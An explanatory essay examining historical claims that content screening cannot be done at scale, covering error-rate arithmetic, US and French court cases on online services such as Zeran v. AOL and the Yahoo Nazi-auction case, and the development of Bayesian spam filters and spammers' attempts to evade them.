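# Claims That Screening Cannot Be Done at Scale, and How Often They Held Up

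## What it means to call screening impossible, and how to check such a claim

Screening is the practice of checking material against a rule, before or after it reaches people, and acting on the result. Examples include an email service moving a message to the spam folder, a video site blocking an upload, a moderator deleting a post, and an AI company's software stopping a chatbot from answering a dangerous request. Congress used the word in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), which protects American online services from much of the liability for what their users post and describes software that can "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content". In the encyclopedia entry *Content Moderation*, Roberts (2017) defines moderation as "the organized practice of screening user-generated content" to decide whether it suits a given site or jurisdiction.

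An infeasibility claim is a claim that nobody can do a given kind of screening, or that nobody can do it at bearable cost, at least at the size the internet has reached. Companies have made such claims in court, and engineers, civil liberties groups and computer theorists have argued for them on other grounds. It matters whether the claims are right, because a court that believes no service could check its users' posts has a strong reason not to hold the service responsible for them, and a company that believes the same has a strong reason not to try.

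### Seven kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that people cannot review everything. Gillespie, who studies social media platforms, wrote in the magazine *Logic* that there is too much material for moderators to look at each item in advance, and quoted a policy manager at the photo site Flickr who called the scale "just unfathomable". This is correct about human reviewers, but it doesn't settle what software can do, or what people can do once software has filtered out most of the material.

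Another claim is that no technique exists. This can be true only as of a particular date, since a technique can appear the following year, and the claim also needs to specify what cannot be detected. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish systems that match an upload against a store of known items from systems that predict whether something new belongs to a forbidden category. The claim that software cannot recognise hate speech may therefore be true in a year when software can already recognise copies of a known photograph.

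Another claim is that no technique can be perfect. This is nearly always true, but it is not an argument for doing nothing, as Masnick says of his own version in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019).

Others grant that screening would work but say it would ruin the service, through expense or some other harm. The digital rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) wrote of companies trying to moderate at scale that "they won't succeed", at least if they put real weight on protecting expression. The prediction depends on that condition, because a company willing to delete a great deal of lawful speech can screen as much as it likes.

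A familiar claim about screening is that evaders always adapt. Gorwa and colleagues describe users who work out which words are on a blacklist and spell around them, while the same crude lists can block an innocent word that contains a rude syllable, such as their example, "association". Evaders do adapt, but so do the engineers who build filters. An exact digital fingerprint of an image stops matching as soon as someone changes the colour of one pixel, so engineers turned to fingerprints based on shapes and other visible features, which survive small edits. Checking the claim means finding out who is ahead after several years of adaptation, and a filter's score on launch day is weak evidence of that.

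People who would write different rule books can still agree about most items, and a service can run on a rule that many of its users would have drafted differently. Some people nevertheless say that screening must fail because nobody agrees what a service should remove. David Turner's online game *No Vehicles in the Park* asks players which of a list of cases break the rule in its title. In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, Luu counted 9,432 different sets of answers among 36,902 players, and only 11.7% of players gave the most popular set. This measure is strict, because a single different answer puts two people in different groups. The second and third most popular sets differed only over a broken Second World War tank in a memorial.

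The remaining claim is that screening is provably impossible. Computer scientists have proved results of this kind about filters for language models, but a proof applies to a real system only to the extent that the system meets the proof's assumptions.

Saying that screening is impossible is different from saying that it ought not to happen, an objection that even a very good filter could not refute. Gillespie makes that separate point in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, arguing that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should".

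### Strict and practical claims

Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from mixing up two claims. The strict claim is that screening cannot be free of errors, and one missed item is enough to prove it. The practical claim is that screening cannot reduce the harm enough to be worthwhile. Showing that a filter will make mistakes doesn't prove the practical claim, so it isn't enough reason to switch the filter off. Testing the practical claim requires finding out how much got through before, how much gets through now, what the mistakes did to people, and what the screening cost.

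The economist Harold Demsetz criticised a similar mistake in his own field, which he called the "nirvana" viewpoint. In a 1969 essay, introduced in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he objected that economists were comparing imperfect institutions with an ideal one, when the real choice was among institutions that all had flaws. For screening, the real alternatives include no screening, waiting for users to complain, or a different filter. A legislator who expects a platform to remove everything illegal and nothing else also makes this mistake. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, assumes that all moderation involves error, and asks which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error a society should prefer.

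### What error rates mean at a billion items a day

A filter, or classifier, is software that sorts items into allowed and not allowed, usually by giving each item a score and flagging those above a threshold. A false positive is an innocent item that the filter flags, and a false negative is a violating item that it misses. Lowering the threshold gives fewer false negatives but more false positives. The catch rate is the share of violating items that the filter flags. The base rate is the share of all items that violate the rule.

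Suppose a service receives 1 billion items a day, and 1 in 1,000 breaks its rule. That makes 1 million violating items and 999 million permitted ones. Its filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted items. It therefore catches 950,000 violations, misses 50,000, and wrongly flags 999,000 permitted items. Slightly more than half of the items it flags are permitted, even though it flags only 1 in 1,000 permitted items.

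Overall accuracy does not help in judging such a filter. It makes 1,049,000 mistakes in a billion decisions, so it is right 99.895% of the time. A filter that flagged nothing would make 1 million mistakes, all of them misses, and would be right 99.9% of the time.

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each item can check 960 in an eight-hour day. Reading everything would take about a million reviewers, but reading only the 1,949,000 flagged items would take about 2,000. If those reviewers made no mistakes, which is unrealistic, the service would end the day with 50,000 violating items instead of a million, and would have removed no innocent ones. It would still be true that people cannot read everything, but anyone who concluded from this that the service could not afford to screen would have overestimated the staff needed by a factor of about 500. Whether 50,000 misses a day is tolerable depends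 on what they are. Nobody would close an email service over 50,000 advertisements for watches, but 50,000 images of child abuse are far more serious.

The base rate matters enormously here. Take the same filter and the same billion items, and change only how common violations are:

| Share of items that violate | Caught | Missed | Innocent items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
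| 1 in 2 | 475,000,000 | 25,000,000 | 500,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 999,990 | 0.9% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through the numbers for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each touching ten records. That means 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an attack. Even if a detector caught all of them, it could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

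Axelsson worried most about the person who has to answer the alarm. Nobody had run experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. By that measure, most operators would not trust the filter whose flags are correct 49% of the time. The comparison may be too pessimistic for moderation, because Axelsson pictured one security officer who probably had other duties, whereas large platforms pay people to read flagged posts all day.

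### Five questions and four verdicts

Checking an infeasibility claim against history means finding out who made it and when, whether it applied a strict or practical standard, what people later built, how well that worked, and what errors it caused. Who made the claim matters because a company facing a lawsuit has an interest in the answer. The date matters because a claim that was right when it was made can be wrong five years later.

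Each claim receives one of four verdicts. A claim "failed" if somebody built the screening it ruled out, and that screening substantially reduced the harm without placing an unbearable burden on people. It was "true only of perfection" if the predicted errors occurred and persisted, but screening was still worth having. It "held" if serious attempts fell short, or succeeded only by imposing burdens that outweighed the benefit. It is "undecided" if nobody has made a serious attempt, the figures that would settle it are secret, or the evidence is mixed.

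Whether a filter is "worth having" is a judgement. One sign is that services kept it running for years when no law required them to. This sign is imperfect because the service benefits from a cleaner site, while the people whose posts it wrongly removes bear much of the harm.

### Why the sample is biased

People are more likely to remember a confident prediction that something couldn't be built if engineers later built it than if nobody ever did. Any collection of well-known infeasibility claims will therefore include too many that failed.

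The surviving account of a claim often comes from an opponent, who may have changed the wording. A campaigner for a new law may report that the industry "said it was impossible" when the industry's lawyer said that screening would be expensive or would make mistakes. The exaggerated version is much easier to refute, which is a reason to check the original words where they exist.

Most figures on how well filters work come from the companies that run them. Gorwa and colleagues, who found the platforms "cagey about the details", had to rely on press releases, company papers and journalism. They repeat YouTube's statement that machine-learning software flagged 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism. That figure leaves out every such video that stayed up. A much worse filter might catch only 100,000 of the million daily violations in the example above, with another 5,000 removed after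 users report them. The company could then truthfully say that software found 95% of what it took down, even though 895,000 violating items were still online.

All of these biases favor the finding that the claimants were wrong. There is also some bias the other way, because the news covers a filter's mistakes but not the spam it blocks. A long list of failed claims should still count for less than its length suggests.

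### Forecasts and outcomes in environmental regulation

Forecasts of a related kind, of what environmental and workplace safety rules will cost, can be checked more systematically because American agencies have to estimate the cost of a major rule before they issue it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared such estimates for 28 rules with later studies of the actual costs. The estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

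This only partly supports the suspicion that warnings about cost are usually overblown. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs came in below the estimates largely because the agencies had misjudged how much the rules would achieve. An earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), covered 25 rules and describes the individual cases. After OSHA set its standard for coke ovens in 1976, industry spent far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Similarly, a filter that turns out cheap because it catches very little would not refute those who warned that screening would be expensive.

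Other forecasts proved wrong because people found new ways to comply. Within a year of OSHA's rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make PVC plastic, a new production process that reduced workers' exposure was on the market. The direct costs came to 20% to 25% of the forecast. Officials considering a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers found ways to adjust and destroyed three animals.

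The comparison with screening is loose because infeasibility claims often come from the party that would have to pay, whereas Harrington and colleagues tested only the forecasts of agencies. They deliberately left out those of industry, which has a motive to exaggerate. A 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which they summarise, looked at both and found somewhat larger overestimates from industry than from the EPA. Harrington and colleagues also had doubts about their own sample, because eight of the 25 rules in the earlier version used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits. That was far more than such rules' share of all regulation, and agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, later examined 34 further comparisons and found only a slight tendency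 to overestimate both costs and benefits.

Harrington and colleagues also describe how an accurate warning can later look false. An industry says a rule will bankrupt it, and the government delays. Engineers use the delay to find a cheaper method, so when the rule takes effect, complying costs little and people remember the warning as a false alarm. Had the government acted at once, the cost might well have been close to what the industry predicted. In 1986, when governments were preparing to phase out CFCs, the coolants that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the substitute HFC-134a. From 1991, most new American cars had it in their air conditioners. A manufacturer who said in 1986 that HFC-134a was not available would have been right, but the claim would have stopped being true within five years.

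## Online services and the courts from 1991 to 2001

In the early 1990s many Americans went online through companies such as CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL), whose subscribers dialled in by telephone and posted messages on bulletin boards. The writer of a damaging message was often anonymous, so the person it harmed sued the company. Judges had to decide how far a company should be liable for messages that none of its staff had read.

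Libel law already had rules for older businesses in a similar position. Fried (1999) explains in *Dodging the Communications Decency Act when Analyzing Libel Liability of On-line Services* that a newspaper is liable for what it prints because its editors choose the contents. A bookshop is liable only for books that it knew, or had reason to know, were libellous, and a telephone company is not liable for what its callers say. Judges protected bookshops partly because they thought it unreasonable to make booksellers read their entire stock, and expected that such a duty would lead them to stock fewer books. American courts had therefore accepted a claim that screening printed material was infeasible before anyone made a similar claim about computers.

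### Three rulings before Section 230

In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.*, Judge Leisure (1991) gave CompuServe the same legal protection as a bookshop. The suit concerned Rumorville, a newsletter that another firm wrote and loaded onto CompuServe's system without giving CompuServe a chance to read it first. Leisure wrote that it would be "no more feasible for CompuServe to examine every publication it carries" than for any other distributor (quoted by the Digital Media Law Project). He was comparing CompuServe with a library or a newsstand, and the comparison did not establish whether software could screen short messages.

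Prodigy lost a similar case in 1995 because it did screen. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued over postings on Prodigy's Money Talk, the most widely read financial bulletin board in the country. Prodigy marketed itself as a service for families. *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article in the *Journal of Internet Law*, describes how the company had published content guidelines, appointed "Board Leaders" to enforce them, and installed software that checked every posting for offensive language before it appeared. Judge Stuart Ain concluded that a company with so much control over its boards was a publisher, like a newspaper.

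By 1995 Prodigy, a large online service, was already using software to screen every message on its boards before publication. The software looked for rude words, so it could not screen for libel. An accusation of fraud need not contain a rude word, and no list of words can establish whether an accusation is true.

Boehm (1998), in *A Brave New World of Free Speech*, calls the result a "Catch-22" because a service was liable for libel it missed only if it had tried to keep libel off its boards. Prodigy had warned Ain that services would stop screening. He answered that the company wrongly assumed customers would not pay for the extra control and the legal risk that came with it.

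Later that year, the two sides in a copyright case, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, disputed whether prescreening was possible. The center controls the writings of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, was posting passages from them to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. His messages went through a small bulletin board and then through Netcom, a large internet access provider. Netcom refused to act on the center's complaints, saying that it could not prescreen Erlich's messages and that cutting off the bulletin board would also cut off hundreds of other people. The center's expert replied that an easy change to Netcom's software would let it pick out messages containing particular words or coming from particular people. Netcom admitted that such reprogramming might be possible.

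Judge Ronald Whyte accepted the broad claim that screening was infeasible. He would not hold Netcom directly liable for copies its computers made automatically, and remarked that nobody could in practice separate the infringing data from the innocent among the billions of bits crossing the network. He left the narrow claim open, and whether Netcom should have done something about Erlich once it had heard about him was a question for trial. The parties settled, so no jury weighed the expert's evidence. The distinction between checking everything and acting on a complaint came up again when record companies sued the music-sharing service Napster.

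### Section 230 and *Zeran v. AOL*

Members of Congress disliked the Prodigy ruling. During a House debate in August 1995, Representative Bob Goodlatte argued that services like Prodigy could not edit what reached their boards, because it would amount to "thousands of pages of information every day". In *Memorandum in Support of Defendant's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, AOL's lawyers Kline, Carome and colleagues (1997) quoted the speech as evidence of what Congress had understood. Prodigy was an awkward example for Goodlatte, because its software was already checking all those pages, though not for libel.

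Section 230 became law in February 1996. Its first rule bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and its second protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. The congressional report on the bill lists overruling the Prodigy decision among the bill's purposes. Congress plainly wanted services to be free to screen, but it was less clear whether a service would still be liable, as a bookshop would, for a libel it knew about and left up.

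Kenneth Zeran's case settled that question. On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, and he could not change the number because he used it for his business. AOL deleted the advertisement after he complained, but new ones appeared over the following days under slightly altered screen names. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes, and some callers threatened to kill him.

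Zeran sued AOL for negligence. His brief disclaimed any duty for AOL to examine messages before it received a complaint. He argued that once AOL knew of the hoax, it should have promptly removed the posting, told subscribers it was false and stopped it from reappearing. To stop it from reappearing, his lawyers wrote, AOL needed to search only for his telephone number. They alleged that the technology to block postings by name, number or key phrase already existed. AOL answered that it would have to review every later message on its entire system indefinitely.

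Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest very different amounts of work. Software searching for one telephone number has to scan every message, but it needs no judgement to do so. AOL put its traffic at hundreds of thousands of messages a day, and Prodigy was already checking each of its own postings against a list of words. The prankster could have spelled the number out or broken it up with spaces, though readers still had to be able to dial it. The filter would also have blocked some innocent messages, including Zeran's own business advertisements. AOL could also have checked new members before letting them post, which would not have required reading any messages. It let them post first, and the prankster kept opening new accounts with false names and credit card details.

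The appeals court ruled for AOL in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* in November 1997. Wilkinson (1997) held that Section 230 barred any claim that would make a service liable for what its users wrote, even after a complaint. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by EFF, that it would be "impossible" for services to screen "each of their millions of postings" for problems.

These are the court's words, and nobody had tested them. AOL had asked for judgment on the pleadings, when judges take the facts in the complaint as true and hear no witnesses, so no engineer testified about what software could do or what it would cost. The sentence also describes a bigger job than Zeran had asked for. Wilkinson did address the smaller job, but focused on the work of judging complaints. He wrote that each notice would require a quick investigation, a legal opinion and an editorial decision, and that the number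 of postings would make this "an impossible burden". He may have been right about the legal opinions, but one was hardly necessary in this case, because Zeran, whose number appeared in the advertisement, had telephoned AOL to say that he had not placed it.

The best defence of the ruling concerns how legal pressure affects companies, and it would hold even if screening were cheap. If a service can be sued for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, it will usually take the message down. Anybody who dislikes a true statement could then get rid of it by complaining, and Wilkinson thought this would chill speech as surely as liability without notice. Kline and colleagues added that a service whose duties began when it learned of a libel would have good reason not to look for one.

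Critics said Wilkinson had misread the statute. The article *Zeran v. AOL* points out that Congress gave the provision a heading about blocking and screening offensive material, and that the congressional report on it never mentions free speech. On this reading, Congress meant to protect services that screened, and left the bookshop rule in place for those that ignored a complaint. The article concedes that Wilkinson's account of the chilling effect may be correct as policy.

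Boehm describes a 1998 case in which a Washington court considered whether AOL was liable for what the gossip columnist Matt Drudge wrote. AOL paid Drudge $36,000 a year, promoted him to its subscribers, and kept the right to demand changes to his column. It could have read that one column, whether or not it could have screened millions of anonymous postings. The judge said he would have sided with the couple who were suing if the question had been open, but he held that Section 230 protected AOL.

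Meanwhile, companies were voluntarily taking on more of the work that had been called impossible. *Internet e-ethics in Confrontation with an Activists' Agenda* (Le Menestrel, Hunter and de Bettignies, 2001) reports that by early 2000, Yahoo and the auction site eBay were removing offensive material when users or campaigners protested. This shows that large services could handle at least some notices, though it does not refute Wilkinson, because a company acting voluntarily can ignore the hard complaints.

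### The Yahoo case in Paris

In February 2000 Marc Knobel, a researcher in Paris who tracked neo-Nazi groups, searched Yahoo's American auction site for "nazi" and found 800 items for sale. One was a replica box of Zyklon B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz. Displaying such items for sale was a crime in France but lawful in the United States. Yahoo's French site did not carry the auctions, but anyone in France could open the American one. The French anti-racism league LICRA and the Union of Jewish French Students sued Yahoo. On May 22 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the company to take all necessary measures to "dissuade and make impossible" access to the auctions from France.

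Yahoo's lawyers focused on the word "impossible". Le Menestrel and colleagues describe how they spent the next two months showing that no technique could keep out every French user, without discussing what a partial block might achieve. "We knew it was impossible to do it," the company's lawyer Greg Wrenn said of the order. Yahoo also made a practical claim, summarised in *Interim Court Order* (Gomez, 2000), that even if suitable means existed, they would be unduly expensive, might put the company in jeopardy and would to some degree compromise the existence of the internet.

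Gomez appointed three experts to find out: François Wallon, a French court expert; Ben Laurie, a British software engineer; and Vinton Cerf, an American who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. He asked them which kinds of filtering Yahoo could use and how effective each would be, assuming none would be 100% effective. With the second question, he set aside the strict claim and asked for evidence on the practical one.

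The experts first explained how a website can tell where a visitor is. Any device on the internet needs an IP address, a number that other computers use to send it data. The address of Yahoo's auction site, for instance, was 216.115.104.70. Internet authorities hand out addresses in blocks to access providers, and a provider usually assigns one to each customer for the length of a connection. A website can look up a visitor's address in a database to find which provider holds that block. If the provider operates in France, the customer is probably there too.

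To estimate how often this would work, the experts asked the French association of access providers (AFA). It replied that 20.57% of connections came through providers whose addresses did not appear as French. A survey had found that 87% of people who connected from home used an AFA member. Multiplying the other 79.43% of connections by 87% gives 69%, and the experts estimated that about 70% of French users' addresses could be matched to a provider in France.

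The method failed for around 30% of French users. The experts put the exceptions caused by international providers and private networks at around 20%. AOL's customers in France appeared to be in Virginia, because AOL used the network of an American company based there. Large firms routed their employees' traffic through private networks that might join the internet in another country. Some users hid behind "anonymizer" sites, which replaced their address with another. Several companies that sold location databases had told the experts that they could do what the court wanted. The experts examined one, Infosplit, and found that it could not locate AOL's French customers either.

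Wallon and Laurie proposed asking visitors whose addresses the database could not place to declare their nationality, either on the auction home page or after searching for "Nazi". A cookie, a small file on the visitor's computer, would store the answer so that the site did not have to ask again. They thought that the database and the declarations together would filter successfully in nearly 90% of cases. That would require about two-thirds of the unidentified 30% to tell the truth, and the pages that Gomez quoted from their report cite no survey or trial of whether people would.

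The 90% was also an estimate of how many French visitors Yahoo could recognise, and recognising the objects was a separate problem. Sellers generally put the word "Nazi" in the description because it attracted buyers, which made the objects easier to find. The experts suggested hiding such items from French visitors, or refusing searches from France that included the word. At the hearing they added that a good filter would need about ten words in combination. An item whose seller did not mention its origin would get through. Yahoo's lawyer had also argued that a keyword filter would block books and sites opposed to Nazism, which use the same words. The experts did not estimate how often either error would occur.

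They did warn that there was no reason to expect the 70% figure to hold in future, because access providers were becoming more international, more traffic was travelling inside other traffic that hid its origin, and users were increasingly intent on privacy.

Cerf wrote separately that people could lie in their declarations. Yahoo would have to question visitors from all over the world to find the French ones, and many would consider the question an invasion of privacy. Users who refused or deleted cookies would have to answer again on every visit. He concluded that relying on users' locations for this kind of filtering did not appear "very feasible". At the hearing on November 6 he went further, warning that a blocking system on an internet with 100 million sites, and soon a billion, could block the whole system, according to Antiques Trade Gazette's *It is possible to censor the Web, experts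 tell judge*.

Yahoo relied heavily on Cerf's note, but Judge Gomez found that it did not contradict the 70% estimate, which Cerf had accepted in court. Gomez's most damaging point was that people in France who opened the American auction site saw advertisements in French, so Yahoo was already working out where they were. Yahoo called this technology crude. Gomez replied that the company must then be wasting its money or misleading its advertisers, and he believed neither. He added the safeguard of checking where buyers wanted parcels sent, which did not depend on internet addresses. Yahoo had offered no convincing study of the cost, and it already banned the sale of human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals.

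On November 20 Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs, about $13,900, for each day of delay. Laurie, who had helped write the majority's advice, later called the solution "half-assed and trivially avoidable". That is fair, since anybody could defeat the filter by lying, but most people who come across an auction by accident have no reason to lie.

### What Yahoo did next, and location blocking today

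Yahoo never built the filter. In December 2000 it asked an American court to declare the French orders unenforceable, and JTA reported that its lawyers were still saying it could not block certain users. In early January 2001 the company removed Nazi items from its auctions for users worldwide. Le Menestrel and colleagues count about 140 exceptions, including collectible coins, stamps and anti-Nazi books and films. King (2001), in *Yahoo! Back on Trial Over Nazi Issues*, mentions a new monitoring programme to keep such goods from being offered. Yahoo gave ethical reasons for the ban and denied that the lawsuit had caused it. Wrenn said the company had already been planning to charge sellers and did not want to profit directly from these sales.

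The ban probably cost less than location filtering, but it stopped American collectors from buying lawful goods on the site, the outcome Yahoo had said it wanted to avoid. The remaining lawsuits resolved little. French courts acquitted Yahoo's former chief executive, Tim Koogle, of justifying crimes against humanity, and JURIST (2005) reported that an appeals court had upheld his acquittal. The American case ended without a ruling on whether free speech rights protected Yahoo from the French orders, according to Out-Law News' *Yahoo!'s Nazi auctions appeal dismissed in US*.

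Location blocking has since become routine. Video services offer different films in different countries, and betting sites turn away visitors from places where they have no licence. Social networks hide a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere. Several American newspapers blocked European readers in 2018 to avoid the European Union's new privacy law, and Pornhub has blocked visitors from American states whose laws would require it to check their ages. The anonymizers that worried the experts have also become an ordinary consumer product, the virtual private network (VPN), which lets a viewer in Paris appear to be in New York. Film studios know this and still require location blocking in their contracts, which suggests that they find it useful even though some viewers get around it.

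It is still undecided whether a service can screen millions of postings for libel. People could not read them all, and the software of the 1990s could not determine whether an accusation was true. But the *Zeran* ruling removed the legal reason to try, and AOL never ran the much simpler filter that Zeran had asked for. When large platforms later used software to check every post, they looked mostly for other kinds of material. Yahoo's claim that it could not keep French users out was true only in the sense that it could not block all of them. Determined users still get around location blocks, but services find the blocks useful. Yahoo's warning that the cost might endanger the company did not hold up.

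## Spam filters and the predictions that they would fail

Email providers started screening for spam, or unsolicited bulk email, without a court order because customers hated it and it clogged the providers' servers. The anti-spam company Brightmail estimated that spam made up 40% of all email by early 2003 (CSO Magazine, 2003). But many of the engineers who knew email best doubted that anyone would find a solution.

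*Why Your Anti-Spam Solution Won't Work* is a form letter that was a standard joke reply to people who thought they had solved spam. The sender marks the proposal as technical, legislative, market-based or vigilante, then ticks the reasons it will fail, such as that the police will not put up with it or that it needs everybody to cooperate at once. One box reads "Eternal arms race involved in all filtering approaches". The copy in circulation dates the form to about 2000, but a line about "a bad federal law" probably refers to the CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in December 2003.

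The joke made some serious points. Nobody was in charge of email, so nobody could order a change, and any new system had to work alongside all the mail servers already running. An idea that helped only after most of them had adopted it would never get started. The blog post *Spam* (2003), about a similar list of jokes, compares simple cures for spam to perpetual motion machines, whose inventors keep adjusting the details of a design that cannot work in any version. The comparison seems fair for one of its examples, a charge of a penny per email, but nobody had proved that filtering was hopeless in the same way. The form also made rejection too easy, because every proposal has flaws and a tick does not show how much a flaw matters. For example, "Mailing lists and other legitimate email uses would be affected" is true of almost any spam filter, including ones that people are glad to have.

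### How Graham's filter worked

In 2002 many filters relied on hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent messages. He then tried counting words, and described the result in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Filters of this kind are called Bayesian, after Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability based on evidence.

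Graham began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. His program split each message into words, including those in the formatting code and in the headers, the lines that record a message's origin and route. It counted how often each word appeared in each group, then calculated the probability that a message containing that word was spam. *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002) gives the example of "cash" appearing 200 times in 1,000 spam messages and 3 times in 500 good ones. The rates are 0.2 and 0.006, so the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971.

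His own filter counted every appearance of a word in good mail twice, to reduce the chance of blocking an innocent message. That would lower the figure for "cash" to 0.943. Words that appeared only in spam got 0.99, words that appeared only in good mail got 0.01, and words new to the filter got 0.4.

When a new message arrived, the program picked the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 in either direction. It combined them with this formula:

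P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

If P was above 0.9, the program treated the message as spam.

Suppose a message has three telling words, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.05. Multiplying them gives 0.048015. Multiplying their complements, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.95, gives 0.000285. P is 0.048015 / 0.0483, or about 0.994, so the message goes to the spam folder even though one of its words is strong evidence that it is legitimate. A second word at 0.05 would lower P to 0.899, and the message would just reach the inbox.

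The formula assumes that words occur independently and that a message is as likely to be spam as not before its words are considered. Neither is true of real email. Words like "cash" and "prize" tend to appear together, so the formula counts much the same evidence twice and gives results too close to 0 or 1. This did little harm when sorting mail. Few messages scored near the middle, and Graham found that it hardly mattered where he set the threshold.

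The words that counted as innocent depended on whose mail it was. Graham wrote about the programming language Lisp, so the word "Lisp" worked almost like a password for reaching him, one that a spammer would not know. But one spam got through because it happened to be full of programming terms that also appeared in his real mail.

Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin had presented a filter based on the same idea in 1998. It caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of good mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham reported that his own filter had caught all but 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month, or 99.75%. He had found five false positives so far among about 7,740 good messages, a rate of 0.06%. Someone who gets 100 good messages a day would lose more than one a day at the 1998 rate and about one every 17 days at Graham's.

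Graham attributed the difference to details. Pantel and Lin trained their filter on only 160 spams and 466 good messages, did nothing to favor innocent mail, and ignored the headers, which he thought was probably the biggest mistake. He had not rerun their experiment, and he had tested his own filter only on his own mail. He also did not trust his 0.06% figure, because five errors are too few for a reliable rate. But the gap is large, and an engineer who read the 1998 results could reasonably have decided that statistical filters would never be good enough.

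### The forecast that filters would stop working

In November 2002 the programmer Jeremy Bowers published *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*. He accepted that Bayesian filters would probably catch more than 90% of current spam, but argued that this would not last. Spammers were already downloading SpamAssassin, a free filter based on hand-written rules, and rewriting their messages until they passed. He predicted that they would build their own Bayesian filters and rewrite their messages to pass those too.

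Bowers expected good filters to make the problem worse. Spam that got past them would contain no suspicious words and might look like a note from a colleague recommending a web page. People would no longer be able to spot it by glancing down their inbox, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop real notes from colleagues. He saw no better method coming, because Bayesian methods were already among the best in artificial intelligence for sorting text. If they failed, he thought, the only options left were to charge for email or to build networks of people who vouched for each other.

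Bowers also set a deadline, which few people who make infeasibility claims do. He predicted that the filters would stop working less than a year after they came into wide use, and offered to meet anyone who disagreed on an agreed day to see who was right. Some readers replied that each person's filter would be different. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two*, he answered that a message able to beat an average filter would beat a personal one at least 80% to 90% of the time. He predicted that accuracy would slip to 90% and then tumble to 50%. He also sketched a program that would steer a spammer towards innocent-looking words, and thought he could write it in three weeks.

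The forecast was wrong. By August 2003 AOL had released Bayesian filters to its customers, and Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that he was still catching more than 99.7% of his spam. In a post called *Bayesian Filters*, apparently from January 2004, Bowers wrote that he was "probably wrong", since by his reckoning the filters had been in wide use for about six months and still worked. He had not seen anyone try the attack he had described, and he admitted that he had overestimated spammers. In a Slashdot discussion, *Filter-foiling Gibberish Becoming A Spam Staple* (2004), one user said that his Bayesian filter had begun missing a lot of spam in the past week or two, but others said that theirs had no trouble.

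Bowers was right that spammers would adapt. They padded their messages with random words and passages from books, and they misspelled the words that gave them away. Misspelling backfired in Graham's filter, which gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because honest people hardly ever write "V1agra". Padding was more of a threat. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2005 experiment in which Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that adding random or common words did not fool a Bayesian filter. They did better with words that were much more frequent in good mail than in spam. Adding 150 or fewer of these words got half of the previously blocked spam through, and 30 were enough if the spammer could test messages on the filter first. Bowers was therefore also right that almost everyone's filter treats some words as signs of good mail.

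His assumption that spam could become bland and still make money was weaker. Tim Peters, who worked on the free filter SpamBayes, argued in Rubin's newsgroup thread *OT* (2003) that spammers used capital letters and huge fonts because these brought in customers. A message that could have come from your grandmother might not sell enough to cover even the tiny cost of sending it. Graham cited a spammer who charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. If filters cut the number of replies by a factor of 100, that service would be worth $220. Bland notes with a link did arrive, much as Bowers had predicted, and by August 2003 they made up most of the spam that still got past Graham's filter, but only 0.3% of his spam was getting through.

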